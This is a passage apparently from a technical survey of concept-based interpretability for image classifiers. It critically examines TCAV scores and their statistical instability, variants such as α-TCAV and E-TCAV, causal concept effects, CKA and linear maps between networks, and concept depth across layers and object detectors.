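A more serious problem is that the concept photographs stay the same in all 500 runs. Suppose someone presents 30 random photographs as a concept. Their average activation differs slightly by chance from that of photographs in general, and this difference affects every CAV. In the simplest case, the CAV is a difference of means, each run draws 30 new random photographs, and all the zebras have the same gradient. The sign of the sensitivity then depends on two chance deviations of the same typical size, one from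 the concept set, which stays constant, and one from the random set, which changes with every run. If the constant one equals one standard deviation of the other, 84% of the runs will have the same sign, and the result will be statistically significant. By this arithmetic, about nine in ten meaningless "concepts" would pass. It would be better to compare a concept's score with the scores of many other fixed sets of random photographs, which show how far from 0.5 a meaningless set can score.

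The test can't detect poor concept alignment either. A "striped" vector that partly stands for animals may reliably raise the zebra score.

### Zebras, captions and eye scans

Kim and colleagues first applied the score to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results matched common sense: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras, but its vectors failed the significance test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always scored highest. Other results suggested biases in the training data. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and images of arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tried.

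Such results are plausible, but a method that only picked up what tends to appear with zebras would also rank stripes first. To create a case where they could check the answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to recognise a cab from either the car or the word "cab". They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words, including one with none replaced. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions should do badly.

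For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions, and the TCAV score was higher for the image than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions in training, and so did the TCAV score for the image. This is good evidence that the score can track what a network uses. But the check is only approximate, because accuracy without captions shows that a network can recognise a cab from the car, not how much it relies on the car when there is also a caption. With four networks and so few classes, the experiment also can't show how often the score is wrong.

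Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output for one picture. They recruited 50 people online and showed each person pictures with their saliency maps, four at a time. Two methods produced the maps, for networks trained with either no wrong captions or only random ones. The participants rated how important the image and the caption were to the network and how confident they felt. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps led to the right answer, the other's did not. The experiment shows a weakness of saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people draw better conclusions from TCAV, because no participant saw TCAV scores.

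In the medical example, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade also had a fairly high score, which is consistent with the network often mistaking grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight at grade 1. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether this would correct the errors.

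### Why more data may not steady the score

Because the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, a small change in the CAV can reverse a photograph's contribution. If the CAV in the example were turned about 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivities of photographs 3 and 4 would become −0.2 and 0.2, so each would count the opposite way. The score would stay at 0.8 only because the two changes cancel out.

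Using more random photographs steadies the CAV, as an earlier section explained, and the sensitivities become steadier at the same rate. The TCAV score need not. Wenkmann and Garreau trace this to photographs whose sensitivity is zero, and in *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues work it out with a simple model. For one photograph, they treat the sensitivity as normally distributed over repeated draws, with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of pictures used for the CAV. The chance that the sensitivity is positive is then

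Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If μ is zero, this chance is one half whatever N is. A thousand times more pictures would bring the sensitivity much closer to zero, but its sign would remain a coin toss. The effect on the score of a whole class depends on how many of its photographs lie near zero.

The usual remedy is to average the TCAV scores from s separate sets of random photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau show that this reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s, but Schnoor and colleagues object that each CAV is then noisier. Dividing the pictures among several CAVs makes the score more stable for photographs with no true sensitivity, but understates clear sensitivity. Suppose √N μ/σ is 2 for some photograph. One CAV from all the pictures gives a positive sensitivity with probability Φ(2), or 0.98. Dividing the pictures among four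 CAVs halves the value, so the expected score falls to Φ(1), or 0.84, and the variance rises from 0.022 to 0.033. For a photograph with no true sensitivity, the same division reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.0625.

α-TCAV uses all the pictures for one CAV and replaces the hard count of 0 or 1 with a gradual one. In the version Schnoor and colleagues recommend for calibrated probabilities, each photograph contributes

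Φ(S/τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of its sensitivity over possible CAVs. Under their model, and with no prior opinion about μ, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A second version divides S/τ by √(s − 1) before applying Φ. It has the same expected value as averaging over s runs, and its variance is no larger.

Suppose the first version is applied to the five zebras, and each coordinate of the CAV varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then τ is 0.3 times the length of the gradient. Photographs 3 and 4, whose signs are easy to flip, contribute 0.68 and 0.32 instead of 1 and 0. Photographs 1 and 2 contribute 0.98 and nearly 1, and the score becomes 0.79. Photograph 5 also contributes 0.98, the same as photograph 1, because its gradient is a tenth as long, which makes both its sensitivity and its τ a tenth as large. α-TCAV therefore accounts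 for uncertainty about the sign, but it still counts a tiny effect in full if the sign is certain.

Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on photographs of ten bird species, using ten attributes as concepts and redrawing the CAV 250 times in each setting. The ordinary TCAV score varied the most, and the version that matches averaging varied the least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so someone who only wants to know which of several concepts matters most gains little from α-TCAV. The choice of examples could matter more, and smoothing the count can't correct for it. A direction computed from all the birds together gave considerably different scores from one computed from contrasts within each species, presumably because some attributes are common only in certain species.

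### Scores from different layers

TCAV scores also vary with the layer, as the disagreements Nicolson and colleagues found between layers show. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in three classifiers trained on ImageNet, with 50 pictures per concept and ten random sets. The table gives the average score for the class "zebra" across layers, with the standard deviation between layers in brackets. "Fused" is the score after the paper's proposed correction.

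| Concept | Method | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | TCAV | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.593 (0.073) | 0.601 (0.145) |
| | Fused | 0.699 (0.042) | 0.597 (0.050) | 0.600 (0.017) |
| Zigzagged | TCAV | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.578 (0.051) | 0.618 (0.095) |
| | Fused | 0.503 (0.027) | 0.597 (0.049) | 0.628 (0.031) |
| Dotted | TCAV | 0.463 (0.218) | 0.470 (0.063) | 0.484 (0.130) |
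| | Fused | 0.373 (0.019) | 0.479 (0.046) | 0.408 (0.021) |

Stripes clearly lead only in GoogLeNet, one of the two networks in which Kim and colleagues had found that they mattered most. They are barely ahead of zigzags in ResNet50V2 and slightly behind them in MobileNetV2. Kim and colleagues contrasted the textures with one another, whereas He and colleagues contrasted each texture with random pictures. The best-known TCAV result therefore seems to depend on the architecture or on what the textures are contrasted with.

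The correction replaces the separate CAVs of a concept with a single global vector. One set of small networks compresses the CAVs from all layers to the same length. A second network then moves vectors for the same concept closer together and away from vectors computed from random pictures. A third fuses them into one vector, which decoders translate back into each layer's feature space. The TCAV scores vary much less across layers afterwards, but He and colleagues trained the third network to reduce that variance by including it in the loss. If a concept affects the output more through one layer than through another, the fused vector will tend to hide the difference. Zigzags, which He and colleagues count among the irrelevant concepts, also still score as high as stripes in ResNet50V2 and higher than stripes in MobileNetV2.

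Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, propose to use the scores from the penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores, as a substitute for those from nearby layers. In networks such as ResNet50, each class score is a weighted sum of this layer's activations plus a constant:

h(a) = w · a + b

The gradient is then w for every photograph, and the sensitivity is always w · v. Its sign is the same for every zebra photograph, so a single CAV can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Calculating the score takes only one dot product, without any zebra photographs. A score of 1 in this layer isn't a sign of a strong effect, because half of all random directions would also give a score of 1.

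To check whether the substitute works, Aslam and colleagues define the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their TCAV scores. If a concept scores 1.0 in the penultimate layer and 0.7 in an earlier one, the agreement is 0.7. They tested RoBERTa, a language model, on one text dataset and three image networks on four image datasets. The tests covered 28 concepts and 50 combinations of concept and class, and mainly used Pattern-CAVs. The table shows the agreement for ResNet50, counting back from the penultimate layer.

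| Steps back | Faces (CelebA) | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Artificial shapes (SCDB) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 |

Aslam and colleagues conclude that agreement is predominantly above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one. Over the five layers they list for each image network, 45 of the 60 values exceed 0.75, and all five values for RoBERTa are 1.000. But on ImageNet, where the only concept was stripes and the classes were four animals, ResNet50's agreement fell below 0.5. Two scores on the same side of 0.5 can't differ by more than 0.5, so for at least one animal, stripes counted in favour of the class in one layer and against it in the other. In DenseNet121 on the face pictures, agreement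 was 0.200 one layer back and 0.999 two layers back, so a layer's closeness to the output doesn't guarantee agreement.

The Pattern-CAV gave steadier scores than a linear SVM in most settings. For neckties and the class "not blond" in one late layer of DenseNet121, the SVM's scores averaged 0.452 with a standard deviation of 0.340, while the Pattern-CAV's scores were always 1.000. In the data, 99.35% of the blond people wear no necktie, so the network may have learned to use neckties as a shortcut. Aslam and colleagues therefore take the high score as a sign that the vector points the right way, but the correlation doesn't prove that the network uses the shortcut.

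### Changing the picture instead of the activation

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, make this their main objection. Suppose most street scenes with bicycles also contain cars. If someone edits the cars out and the network's output for "bicycle" stays the same, cars don't explain its decision, however strongly the two go together. Kim was one of the paper's four authors. It defines the causal concept effect as the average output when the concept is present minus the average output when it is absent, with everything else in the picture unchanged:

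CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the network's output for picture I, and "do" means setting the concept C rather than selecting pictures that happen to have it. The neutral value of this measure is 0, compared with 0.5 for the TCAV score.

The simplest test used pictures of a single bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour. Goyal and colleagues could recolour a bar without changing anything else, so they could compute the true effect of colour exactly. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, the network still learned to ignore colour, and the causal effect was 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

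They repeated the comparison with scenes and faces. For the scenes, they pasted a cut-out object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. For the faces, the task was to tell women from men, and the concept was blond hair. Another network added or removed the blond hair, so the effects in the rows for faces are estimates.

| Pictures | Share with the concept in each class | Causal effect | TCAV score |
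|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.723 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.944 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 1.000 |
| Faces | 60% and 40% | 0.049 | 0.755 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.176 | 0.953 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.523 | 1.000 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overstates the importance of concepts correlated with the class. Most rows don't prove this, because the two columns measure different things. A small effect in the same direction for every picture should give a TCAV score of 1, and within each group of pictures the score rises with the causal effect. The rows do show that nobody can tell the size of an effect from a TCAV score.

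The result for the bars with no causal effect is harder to defend. The discrepancy may arise because the causal effect is measured on the network's final output, a probability, while TCAV uses the logit. When the probability is already close to 1, the logit can change with almost no change in the probability. For example, a rise in the logit from 7 to 8 raises the probability in a two-class problem from 0.9991 to 0.9997. The network might therefore respond slightly to colour in a way that never alters its answer. The CAV could also be poorly aligned with the concept. If the example pictures for "red" were mostly horizontal bars, the CAV would partly represent orientation, which the network does use. Measuring the change in the logit when a bar changes colour would test the first explanation, and computing the CAV from equal numbers of red horizontal and red vertical bars would test the second.

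Even with a well-aligned CAV, the gradient gives only the effect of a very small step. Suppose a neuron in the next layer sets negative values to zero and currently receives −1. A tiny increase leaves its output at zero, so its gradient is zero, but adding the whole concept might raise its input by 3 and its output by 2. The gradient can also overstate the effect of a large step if the output reaches a limit along the way.

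The causal concept effect is an average, so it is 0 for a concept that raises the output by 0.3 for half the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half. Measuring it also requires changing one concept and nothing else, which is impossible for concepts that exclude one another and difficult for most photographs. Where Goyal and colleagues couldn't edit pictures directly, they trained a generative model to produce pairs that differ only in the concept. In the scenes, where they could check the result, the better of two variants estimated an effect of 0.651 when the true effect was 0.694, and 0.154 when it was 0.13. However, such a model can learn the same correlations as the classifier, so it may draw a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle.

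The causal concept effect also needs only the pictures and the network's outputs, so it can be measured on networks whose internals are inaccessible. However, it is a single number for the whole network and doesn't show at which layer a concept begins to matter.

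## What counts as the same concept and the same depth in two networks

The causal concept effect compares networks by their outputs. Comparing what their layers encode is harder because each layer has its own feature space with its own coordinates.

### Why the vectors don't compare directly

We often can't test whether two networks encode stripes alike by computing the cosine similarity between their "striped" CAVs, because the two vectors must have the same length. Just before the final classifier, for example, ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons and the smaller MobileNetV2 has 1,280.

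Even CAVs of equal length can't be compared directly across networks, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has three neurons and its CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Move the third neuron to the front, and reorder the weights going into and out of the layer to match. Each neuron still has the same inputs and the same influence on later neurons, so the network gives the same answer for every picture. But the CAV is now (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its cosine similarity to the old one is only 0.48. In a layer with 2,048 neurons, a random reordering would usually bring the similarity close to zero if the CAV's weights average about zero, even though the two networks are otherwise identical.

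Networks trained from different random starting weights have the same problem. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 this way and decided against comparing their CAVs. They point out that the probes' outputs can still be comparable. Suppose the second network's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, a₂ = Ua₁, and the CAV has rotated with them, v₂ = Uv₁. Then

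v₂ · a₂ = (Uv₁) · (Ua₁) = v₁ · a₁

because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. The same holds for a reordering of the neurons. The two probes give the same output for every picture, although their vectors have different coordinates. Networks trained separately won't differ by an exact rotation, so researchers have to measure how far the outputs agree.

Distances between concepts within one network also stay the same under a change of coordinates, which is why Fong and Vedaldi compared tables of similarities. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, did something similar for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, using 100 pictures each of cats, dogs and cars. In both networks, cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars. This is weak evidence of a shared organisation, because with only three pairs of concepts the closest pair would match one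 time in three by chance, and because cats already look more like dogs than like cars.

### Four criteria

The claim that two networks learn the same concept can mean at least four things, listed here from weak to strong.

1. A linear probe can read the same labelled concept in both networks.
2. The two probes give the same answers on the same pictures.
3. A linear function of one network's activations predicts how strongly the other network responds to the concept in each picture.
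4. The concept has the same effect on both networks' outputs.

Two networks can meet the first criterion and fail the second. Suppose two probes for "horse" are each 80% accurate, one because its network encodes pasture and the other because its network encodes animal bodies. Each probe misclassifies 20 of 100 pictures, so if they never misclassify the same one, they disagree on 40. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68, with both right on 64 and both wrong on 4. Agreement of 68% is therefore not evidence that the probes have anything in common beyond the labels.

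Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, describe a way to measure how well two networks agree on one concept. The method is to fit a linear readout of the concept to each network, run the same pictures through both, and take the dot product of the two lists of outputs. If the outputs in each list average zero, dividing the dot product by the product of the lists' Euclidean norms gives their correlation. If the only penalty in the fit is on the size of the weights, each readout points in the direction of that network's Pattern-CAV. As with any probe, the test pictures should be ones that were not used to fit the readouts.

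Two networks can also give the same yes-or-no answers and fail the third criterion. Suppose one network has a neuron that detects only whether stripes are present, and the other has that neuron plus one that counts the stripes, which its probe reads. Half the pictures are plain and give a count of 0, and the rest give 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 equally often. Both probes classify the same pictures as striped. But the best prediction of the count from the first network is 0 for every plain picture and 5 for every striped one. This explains 61% of the variance in the count, but only by separating plain pictures from striped ones. The first probe's output can be predicted perfectly from the second network, so this criterion needs a test in both directions.

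The order of these two criteria depends on "the same answers" meaning the same yes-or-no answers. If the probes' outputs also had to match in strength, the second criterion would imply the third, because a probe's output is a linear function of the activations.

Two networks can meet the third criterion but not the fourth. For example, they might have an identical layer in which one neuron responds to stripes and another to manes. The first network's zebra score is three times the stripe neuron's activation, and the second's is three times the mane neuron's. Each network's layer perfectly predicts the other's, and both networks recognise ordinary zebras, but a striped shirt raises the zebra score only in the first network.

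However, meeting the fourth criterion doesn't guarantee meeting the third. Two networks could react the same way when someone edits stripes into a picture, even if one encodes stripes along a direction and the other in scattered clusters. Harvey and colleagues cite a related finding by Maheswaranathan and colleagues that recurrent networks with different architectures solved the same task by similar procedures but arranged their activations differently.

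### A linear map between two networks

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, applied the third criterion to whole layers. They ran ImageNet's training pictures through two networks and looked for the weights W and constants b that minimise the average of

|Wᵀa₁ + b − a₂|²

where a₁ and a₂ are the two networks' final features for the same picture. Each feature of the second network gets its own linear regression on all the features of the first. Moayeri and colleagues allowed only linear maps because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the features.

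The study evaluated the maps on held-out pictures using two measures. R² is the share of the variance in the second network's features that the map predicts. Retained accuracy is the accuracy of the second network's last layer on the mapped features, divided by that network's usual accuracy. The study covered ResNets and vision transformers, trained with or without labels, and several versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions.

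R² was above 0.6 for many pairs of networks, and was highest for pairs with the same architecture or training method. Maps that Moayeri and colleagues fitted to pictures from only a third of the ImageNet classes did about as well as maps fitted to pictures from all the classes, which suggests that the maps capture something more general than a list of classes.

Retained accuracy is a less direct sign that two networks are alike, because a high value can instead mean that the source network is informative. Features mapped from supervised vision transformers gave even better accuracy in the other networks' last layers, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to richer features in the source. Maps from a smaller feature space to a larger one did worse, so CLIP's features were easier to predict from other networks' features than theirs were from CLIP's.

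CLIP lets researchers find a concept's direction from words instead of example pictures. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To get a vector for "red food", Moayeri and colleagues insert the phrase into templates such as "a photo of", encode the results and average them. They then compare this vector with another network's picture vectors, mapped into CLIP's space. Lobster pictures matched "red food" well, and those that matched worst showed uncooked lobsters. *Text2Concept*, a shorter version of their paper, also describes the reverse map, which turns CLIP's text vector into a CAV for the other network.

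How well this works depends on the concept. Vision transformers trained without labels sorted pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. For 28 attributes of everyday objects and animals, a ResNet-50 scored 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Object parts were the most reliable attributes and colours the least. Most networks recognised digits only slightly better than chance. The problem could be in the network, the map or the text vector, since CLIP itself struggles with digits. Most networks beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test had just one plain swatch for each of 11 colours.

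Moayeri and colleagues tested whether directions, as well as pictures, carry over from one network to another. For each ImageNet class in three networks, they mapped the last layer's weights into CLIP's space and had a language model turn the result into a single word. People who saw pictures of the class judged the word relevant in 92 to 95% of cases. Relevance is a loose standard, because "animal" would be relevant to hundreds of classes.

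These results show that much of one network's final layer is linearly predictable from another's, but not that any particular concept is. An R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, and a concept that accounts for little variance could lie entirely within that part. Results also depend on how the map is fitted. When Moayeri and colleagues trained the map to classify ImageNet pictures instead of to reproduce CLIP's features, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on tasks similar to ImageNet and fell by about 11 on unrelated ones, such as hair colour and textures.

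Some of the predictability may come from the pictures rather than from what the networks learned. Both networks compute their features from the same pixels, and every network except CLIP was trained on ImageNet. Fitting the same maps from untrained networks would show how much of the predictability remains without training.

A linear map is also a lenient comparison, because two networks can predict each other well and still differ in ways that stricter measures detect. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well several measures tell whether two networks came from the same family. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, linear prediction scored 0.81, a measure based mainly on rotation scored 0.90, and one that compares tables of distances between pictures scored 0.93.

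Despite these limits, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) relies on linear maps to and from CLIP, though it notes that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) applies regression to individual concepts instead of whole layers.

### What a single similarity number leaves out

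Centred kernel alignment (CKA) reduces the comparison of two layers to one number between 0 and 1. Run the same pictures through both networks and put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron. Subtract each column's mean. XXᵀ is then a table of dot products between pictures, which records which pictures are alike in the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, with each treated as one long list:

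CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (|XXᵀ| |YYᵀ|)

Both tables have one row and one column per picture, so the layers can have different numbers of neurons. Reordering the neurons or rotating the activation space does not change either table. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found that CKA consistently matched layers between convolutional networks trained from different starting weights, while several other measures did not.

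A CKA score is weak evidence about whether two networks share any one concept, though. If you assign a random number to each picture and fit a linear readout of those numbers to each network, you can measure how well the two readouts' outputs agree. Harvey and colleagues prove that CKA is the average of this agreement over all such assignments, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. "Striped" is one of infinitely many assignments, and almost none of the others correspond to anything people can name.

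The average also gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose two layers both separate indoor from outdoor scenes along a direction with a variance of 100. Each has one further direction with a variance of 1, which encodes stripes in the first layer and dots in the second. If the three properties are uncorrelated, CKA is

100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999

although no probe could read stripes in the second layer. The opposite can happen as well. Let both layers encode stripes and dots, with variances of 1 and 10 in the first and 10 and 1 in the second. A linear map turns either layer exactly into the other, but CKA is 20/101, or 0.20.

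Experiments show both effects. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted directions from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the ones with the least variance. CKA didn't detect the change until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative sentences had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). In simulated data, *Geometric Stability* (2026) deleted only the direction with the most variance, and CKA dropped from 1.000 to 0.273. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

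Too few pictures can make unrelated layers look alike. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of this spurious similarity, which depends on the ratio of neurons to pictures. If two layers of 2,048 neurons produced only independent random numbers for 100 pictures, their CKA would be about 0.95. In so many dimensions, all the pictures are about equally unlike each other in both layers, so the two tables look nearly the same. With 10,000 pictures, the CKA would be about 0.17.

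Comparing the two networks' readouts of stripes is more informative than CKA for a question about stripes. The choice of measure also matters for the 2023 comparison of three object detectors, which uses two similarity measures.

### How readability changes with depth

A concept's accuracy profile is the accuracy of a linear probe for that concept at each layer of a network. Kim and colleagues measured these profiles on held-out pictures. Accuracy for colours was high in every layer, while accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects and people, was higher in later layers. They regard a probe's accuracy as a rough lower bound on what the layer has learned, since a linear probe can miss a concept that the layer encodes nonlinearly. High accuracy for colours in the first layer is little evidence of learning, because the average red, green and blue values of the pixels would already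 separate many colours.

A concept's influence on the output can change with depth in a different way. In GoogLeNet, Kim and colleagues found that stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while a concept based on people's race had a stronger effect on the class "ping-pong ball" closer to the output.

Konz and colleagues found that one concept becomes harder to detect near the end of the network. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet and probed for two concepts. "Snakes" combined 17 ImageNet classes, and "high-low frequency" meant a border between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. Averaged over five networks, probe accuracy for snakes kept rising with depth. Accuracy for high-low frequency was best in intermediate layers and fell after the third of the network's four stages (groups of blocks that work on grids of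 the same size). Konz and colleagues suggest that the network absorbs the high-low frequency pattern into concepts closer to the class labels. Accuracy for snakes may keep rising because the network's task includes naming them.

The decline was measured on only 20 test pictures, so each picture changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points. A probe with a true accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The spread between the five networks doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because all five were tested on the same pictures.

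For this concept, Konz and colleagues used the ImageNet pictures that most strongly activated known high-low frequency neurons in GoogLeNet. A probe could then detect the concept in ResNet-18, so the two networks meet the first criterion. The concept's depth is harder to compare. The neurons are in the first of GoogLeNet's nine main blocks, while in ResNet-18 the concept stays detectable through the third of four stages. The neurons show that their layer encodes the concept, but a probe might still detect it better in a later layer.

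### Onset, peak and centre

Three numbers can summarise an accuracy profile. The onset is the first layer where held-out accuracy reaches a chosen threshold. The peak is the layer with the highest accuracy. The accuracy-weighted centre is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by how far its accuracy is above chance:

centre = Σ l(Aₗ − 0.5) / Σ (Aₗ − 0.5)

Here Aₗ is the accuracy at layer l, and 0.5 is the accuracy of guessing. The table applies all three to invented profiles for an eight-layer network, with an onset threshold of 0.75.

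| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Onset | Peak | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Fur | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Snake | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 6 | 8 | 6.0 |

"Red" and "fur" have the same peak and the same centre, although "red" is readable in every layer and "fur" mainly in the middle ones. Only the onset distinguishes them, and it depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.85 moves the onset from layer 3 to layer 4 for "fur" and from layer 6 to layer 7 for "snake". If we did not subtract chance when calculating the centre, a layer where the probe only guesses would have a weight of 0.5, and the centre for "snake" would move from 6.0 to 5.0.

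Layer width can also affect a profile. For example, Alain and Bengio's probes took more numbers as input from the later layers of a ResNet. A standard vision transformer does not have this problem because its vectors have the same length in every layer.

### Relative depth

To compare networks with different numbers of layers, researchers divide a layer's number by the total number of layers. Layer 12 of 16 and layer 36 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.75. This makes sense if a network with three times as many layers spreads the same computation over all of them. But a concept might take a fixed number of layers to compute. If the concept of stripes took three layers in any network, it would appear at a relative depth of 0.19 in the 16-layer network and 0.06 in the 48-layer one. Measuring where a concept first appears in networks with different numbers of layers would help distinguish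 these possibilities.

The result depends on what counts as a step. The table shows where the second and third of the four stages end in three ResNets when each block counts as one step.

| Network | Blocks in each stage | End of second stage | End of third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

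If we count in stages, these points are at 0.50 and 0.75 in all three networks. A concept that peaks at the end of the second stage in each network would therefore seem to stay at 0.50 when we count stages, but to move from 0.50 to 0.21 when we count blocks. Counting layers instead of blocks makes little difference in a ResNet, where all the blocks have the same number of main layers, but it can matter a great deal in other networks. If a network has five blocks of two layers followed by five blocks of six, the end of the fifth block is at 0.50 in blocks and 0.25 in layers.

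Relative depth also depends on whether the layers after the backbone are counted. Suppose an object detector has a backbone of 24 layers, followed by 16 more that combine the features and locate the objects. Layer 18 is at 0.75 of the backbone but 0.45 of the whole network, so two studies that count differently will report different depths for it.

None of these choices matters much for a concept with a flat profile, because its peak is meaningless. In the example, "red" peaks at layer 4 with an accuracy of 0.92, but no layer is below 0.90. With 200 test pictures, the standard error of each value is about 0.02, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. A study is more informative if it reports every layer whose accuracy is within about two standard errors of the best. Those are layers 4 and 5 for "fur", only layer 8 for "snake" and all eight layers for "red". A study that reported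 only the peak would put "red" at a relative depth of 0.50, and a new set of test pictures could move it to 0.13 or 1.00 without any change in the network.

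## The comparison of three object detectors

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, compared the layers of three object detectors. They concluded that convolutional networks learn similar concepts whatever their architecture, and that similar concepts emerge at a similar relative depth whatever the number of layers. Three of the four researchers worked at the car supplier Continental, and one intended use is automated driving. An engineer choosing between two detectors can't tell from their error rates what each network has learned or where it stores it.

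The claim about depth varies in strength across the paper. The abstract refers to "similar" depth and the list of contributions to "the same" depth, but the results section claims only that relative depth is the main influence on how similar two layers are. One pair of matching layers at very different depths would contradict the stronger versions but not the weakest.

### Three detectors and two sets of pictures

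YOLOv5s and SSD are one-stage detectors, which predict the boxes around objects and the objects' classes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions that might contain objects and then classifies each region.

The detectors also have different backbones. SSD uses VGG, a plain chain of 13 convolutions. YOLOv5s uses a version of DarkNet with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Faster R-CNN uses MobileNetV3, whose "inverted residual" blocks expand the number of channels, filter them, and reduce the number again, with the residual connection joining the narrow ends.

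All three detectors were trained on photographs from COCO, whose object classes include people but not legs or heads. A detector with a direction for legs therefore developed it without a label for legs.

Mikriukov and colleagues expected the variety of the test pictures to matter, so they used two sets. CelebA has more than 200,000 celebrity portraits, which are similar in composition. The other set contains people from COCO photographs, in many poses and settings. To make the results easier to check by eye, the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 20,000 pixels, which left 2,679 boxes from 1,685 photographs.

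### Overlapping masks

The first measure needs no labels. ICE, the factorisation method described earlier, finds the most common activation patterns in a layer and shows where in a picture each one is active. Mikriukov and colleagues extracted five directions per layer from 100 CelebA pictures and ten per layer from 300 COCO pictures. They then compared the directions from two networks on 100 further pictures from the same collection:

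1. For each direction, compute a heatmap of where it is active in the picture.
2. Rescale the heatmap's values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to a fixed size.
3. Keep the places above a threshold, usually 0.25. They form the direction's mask.
4. Divide the area that both networks' masks cover by the area that at least one of them covers.
5. Average the result over the test pictures.

Suppose two masks each cover 6 cells of a grid and share 4 of them. Together they cover 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 cells, so the overlap is 4/8, or 0.5. If the overlap in a second picture is 0.3, the average over the two pictures is 0.4.

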